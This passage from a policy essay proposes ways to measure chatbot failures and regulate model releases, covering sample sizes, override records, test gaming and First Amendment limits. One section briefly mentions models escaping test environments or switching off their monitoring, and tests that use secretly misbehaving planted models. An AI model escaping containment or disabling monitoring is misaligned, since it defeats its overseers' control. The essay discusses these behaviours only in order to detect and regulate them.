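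The new model could be 2.4 points better or 0.4 points worse, so the test can't tell the two apart. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true one-point improvement, the company would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.01² ≈ 8,150

cases for each model. It could manage with fewer by giving both models the same cases. If they mostly fail on the same ones, with only 1.5 percent of cases tripping the old model alone and 0.5 percent the new model alone, about 1,600 cases would do. The drawback is that a real user would have replied differently to a different answer, so the company can't replay a long conversation exactly.

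A rule that blocked only models shown to be worse would reward small samples, because a company that grades 50 cases can hardly prove anything. The company should instead have to show that the new model is not much worse:

1. Before a release, clinicians grade the new model and the best earlier one without knowing which is which.
2. The company may release the new model only if the top of the 95 percent range for any increase in the failure rate is below one percentage point.
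3. If the result misses this limit, the company grades more cases, fixes the model or holds it back.
4. After the release, if more than 7.6 percent of a week's 2,000 graded conversations fail, the company restores the earlier model within 48 hours.

In the example, the worst plausible increase is 0.4 points, so the company can release the model but can't advertise it as safer. If both models had failed 6 percent of cases, the worst plausible increase would have been 1.5 points, and the company would have had to grade more cases before releasing the model.

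The one-point limit is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, because it allows up to 1,500 more failures a week. Someone should have to defend that figure before they know which product the limit will delay. Comparing each new model with the best earlier one, instead of the latest, keeps small declines from adding up over successive releases.

The 7.6 percent trigger is above the normal weekly range because the company would check it 52 times a year. Chance alone would set off a 7 percent trigger more than once a year, and staff would learn to ignore it. Chance would set off a 7.6 percent trigger about once a decade. The 48 hours are realistic, since OpenAI began restoring its previous ChatGPT model within about a day of noticing that the new one flattered users.

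The same trigger could prompt a wider report. The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025) suggests that companies should consider filing immediately to investors when metrics they already monitor, such as exposure to self-harm, move unusually. A company would still file only if the event mattered to investors, so the regulator needs a separate notice.

### Who can break the rule

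A named executive should apply the rule, and that person's bonus shouldn't depend on revenue or launch dates. Georgetown Law similarly recommends that companies name the executives responsible for safety problems, document who authorised each release, and separate revenue targets from safety decisions.

Following the rule will sometimes be a mistake. For example, the current model might have a security hole that exposes users' conversations, and the only quick fix might be to release a new model that narrowly fails the test. So the chief executive should be able to override the rule, but only with the written agreement of a board member who doesn't work for the company, because most of a chief executive's pay depends on financial results.

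Whoever overrides the rule should sign a record before the release. It should give both failure rates with their ranges, the expected number of extra failures, the reason for the override, the alternatives rejected, and an end date within 30 days. The company would send the record to the auditor and the regulator within three days and publish the number of overrides each year. One override in five years suggests an emergency, while six in one year would show that the company doesn't follow its rule in practice.

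If Meta had a record like this, outsiders would know who, if anyone, had knowingly put the revenue limit ahead of the target for scam ads.

### Making it safe to measure

A company may choose not to measure a harm because plaintiffs could use the findings in court. A law could weaken this incentive by barring plaintiffs from using the count as proof that the company knew about the harm. The protection would apply only if the company used the required method, published the true figure and followed its decision rule. Injured users could still sue, using their own conversations as evidence. The protection shouldn't cover other internal research, because the public learned about Instagram's survey through lawsuits.

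Companies that look more carefully find more failures, as hospitals do. A company should therefore also publish the sample size and the breadth of the screen next to the count, so that readers know how hard it looked.

Clinicians and engineers also need protection, because they will be the first to notice if a manager pressures the graders. Georgetown Law recommends telling staff and contractors how to report unaddressed safety concerns to regulators, including state attorneys general and the SEC, without facing retaliation.

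### What to publish and what to keep secret

US factories didn't clearly cut emissions while only the EPA could see their figures, but they did cut them once rivals could see the figures too. That is a good reason to publish each company's failure rate under its own name. But publishing the rate gives the company more reason to manipulate it, and private feedback can also work, as it did for airline captains. The reasonable compromise is to publish the rates, ranges, definitions and overrides, and to show the conversations and test questions only to the auditor and regulator.

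Test scores can mislead whether the questions stay the same or change. Reusing the same questions lets a company compare models over several years, but its engineers may end up training the model to pass them. Meta did something similar in Japan when it deleted the scam ads that regulators were likely to search for. If the questions change each time, nobody knows whether a better score means a better model or easier questions.

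The company could test both the old and new models on 1,000 secret fixed cases and 1,000 fresh ones. If the old model fails 6 percent of the fixed cases and the new model fails 3 percent, but both fail 6 percent of the fresh ones, the new model has probably just learned the fixed cases.

For a release decision, someone should also choose the test cases without knowing which model failed them. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that OpenAI built its mental health tests around cases where its existing models didn't yet give ideal answers. This helps find problems but is a poor way to compare models. Suppose two models each fail 6 percent of all conversations, but different ones. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the second would look almost perfect. This may explain some of the large gains OpenAI reported on these tests. Its estimate of a 65 percent fall in failures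 during live use doesn't have the same flaw, though it depends on a detector.

### Harms too rare to count

None of this arithmetic works for catastrophes. If ten frontier developers each go a year without one, that record alone can't rule out a 26 percent yearly risk for each developer.

Regulators can count near misses instead, such as a model escaping its test environment or switching off its monitoring. The threshold has to be lower than the one in SB 53, which the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet. A decision rule could then require the developer to stop that kind of test after any escape until an outside reviewer has approved the fix. Near misses may not lead to catastrophes the way minor falls at a mine lead to serious ones, so a drop in near misses wouldn't prove that the risk of catastrophe had fallen. But regulators would have incidents to investigate.

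The other useful number is how often the company's safety tests would miss a dangerous model, a concern METR raised about Anthropic's methods. An outside group could secretly train 20 models to misbehave, mix them with normal ones and see how many the tests catch. If the tests caught 19, the estimated miss rate would be 5 percent, low enough that a reassuring result would be informative. But with only 20 models, the true rate could be as high as 25 percent, and a real failure might be nothing like the planted ones. Decisions about this kind of harm will therefore have to rely more on a detailed written assessment.

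### What American courts allow

In the US, a disclosure mandate also has to comply with the First Amendment, because courts treat an order to publish information as a regulation of speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe three tests in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, and whether a law is upheld often depends on which one the judge applies. Under strict scrutiny, the default, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Under intermediate scrutiny, which covers commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. The most lenient test, named after the *Zauderer* case, covers commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial".

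In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Judge Smith, 2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law on social media. The blocked part required platforms to report to the state whether and how their terms defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and to provide statistics on the posts they had flagged (extract on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog). Requiring a number therefore doesn't protect a law from being blocked if the categories behind the number are politically contested.

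Judges disagree on where the line is. In August 2026 a trial judge in New York upheld a similar state law and compared its reports to calorie labels, according to The Jerusalem Post. In March a judge in California refused to block a law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) explains that the judge saw these summaries as commercial speech because they inform people choosing between AI models. But the judge warned that the developer, xAI, might still win later, and the case is on appeal.

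The most useful ruling for harm metrics came on 9 November 2026, from the same appeals court that decided *X Corp.* Business groups had challenged two California climate laws, and the court split the requirements, as WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) describes:

| Requirement | Likely lawful? | The court's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys | Yes | Facts about its own business that bear on investment |
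| Emissions from its suppliers and customers | No | Mostly about other people's conduct |
| Reports on its financial risks from climate change | No | Subjective judgements on a contested subject |

The Ninth Circuit credited studies that found companies cut their emissions by about 7 to 8 percent when they had to report them. But California had offered no evidence that reporting suppliers' and customers' emissions would reduce those emissions, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). Research on whether disclosure changes what companies do can now help decide whether a mandate survives in court. The ruling is preliminary, though, and the whole emissions law could fall if a lower court finds that its lawful and unlawful parts can't be separated.

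On this reasoning, requiring a company to count its own chatbot's failures looks safer than requiring an essay on AI's risks to society. Failures in apps that other companies build on the model are more like suppliers' emissions, so legislators should make whoever runs each app count them. This also limits how much displacement a mandate can track, since legislators can't easily make a company count harm that has moved to someone else.

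The word "failure" is the legal weak point. The same appeals court blocked a law requiring online services to report on risks to children, partly because it made businesses "opine on" harmful content. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements and to avoid imposing the government's framing. A checklist of what the chatbot wrote fits that advice better than a clinician's overall verdict. They also suspect that judges are warier of disclosures that make a product look harmful, as a harm metric is meant to do. The climate ruling is somewhat reassuring, because the court likened emissions figures to product warnings and still let the requirement stand.

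The court also suggested that California could regulate emissions directly. A state could similarly require the release rule itself. That rule limits what a company sells, although a chatbot company might argue that its product's answers are speech too.

### Cost, gaming and secrecy

Companies will object that grading costs too much. If two clinicians each spend ten minutes on a case and earn $150 an hour, a weekly sample of 2,000 cases costs $100,000, or $5.2 million a year. Monthly samples of unflagged users and ordinary conversations bring the total to $7.6 million, not counting extra grading before each release. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that's about 1.5 percent, more than the roughly 0.9 percent that slower digging cost coal mines. A large developer can afford this but a small one can't, so the law should set smaller samples for smaller companies or let them share graders.

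In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that such reporting is feasible because it needs only a small sample, software can find the relevant conversations, and companies already employ moderators. They accepted that medical topics need experts and that covering many languages raises the cost. AI could now do more of the initial review, but a model that fails to detect errors in its own answers may also miss them when grading.

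The objection about gaming is harder to answer. Even with an outside auditor, a company with a lot at stake in 2,000 cases will look for ways to influence them. The safeguards above make faking harder, which is enough if fixing the chatbot becomes easier than faking. An independent record would help more. Crisis services could ask callers which chatbots, if any, they had talked to. This would give researchers something like the hospital admissions that showed Los Angeles restaurants really had become safer.

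Companies also say that publishing data about their users would help competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the market is so concentrated that more competition would be good for consumers. The objection is weak for this metric anyway, because a rival would learn almost nothing about how to build a chatbot from knowing that another one fails 6 percent of users in crisis. Narayanan and Kapoor were too optimistic in hoping that secrecy would damage companies' reputations if people came to value transparency. Most companies that quietly dropped their climate targets faced no visible consequences, which is an argument for making the count compulsory.

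Users have a better claim to secrecy than companies do, because the method requires strangers to read conversations that people had in crisis, mostly without expecting anyone to see them. Software can remove names and places before a clinician sees the text, and the company can tell users about the grading and let them opt out. If many users in crisis opt out, the sample will no longer represent them, so the company should publish the opt-out rate too.
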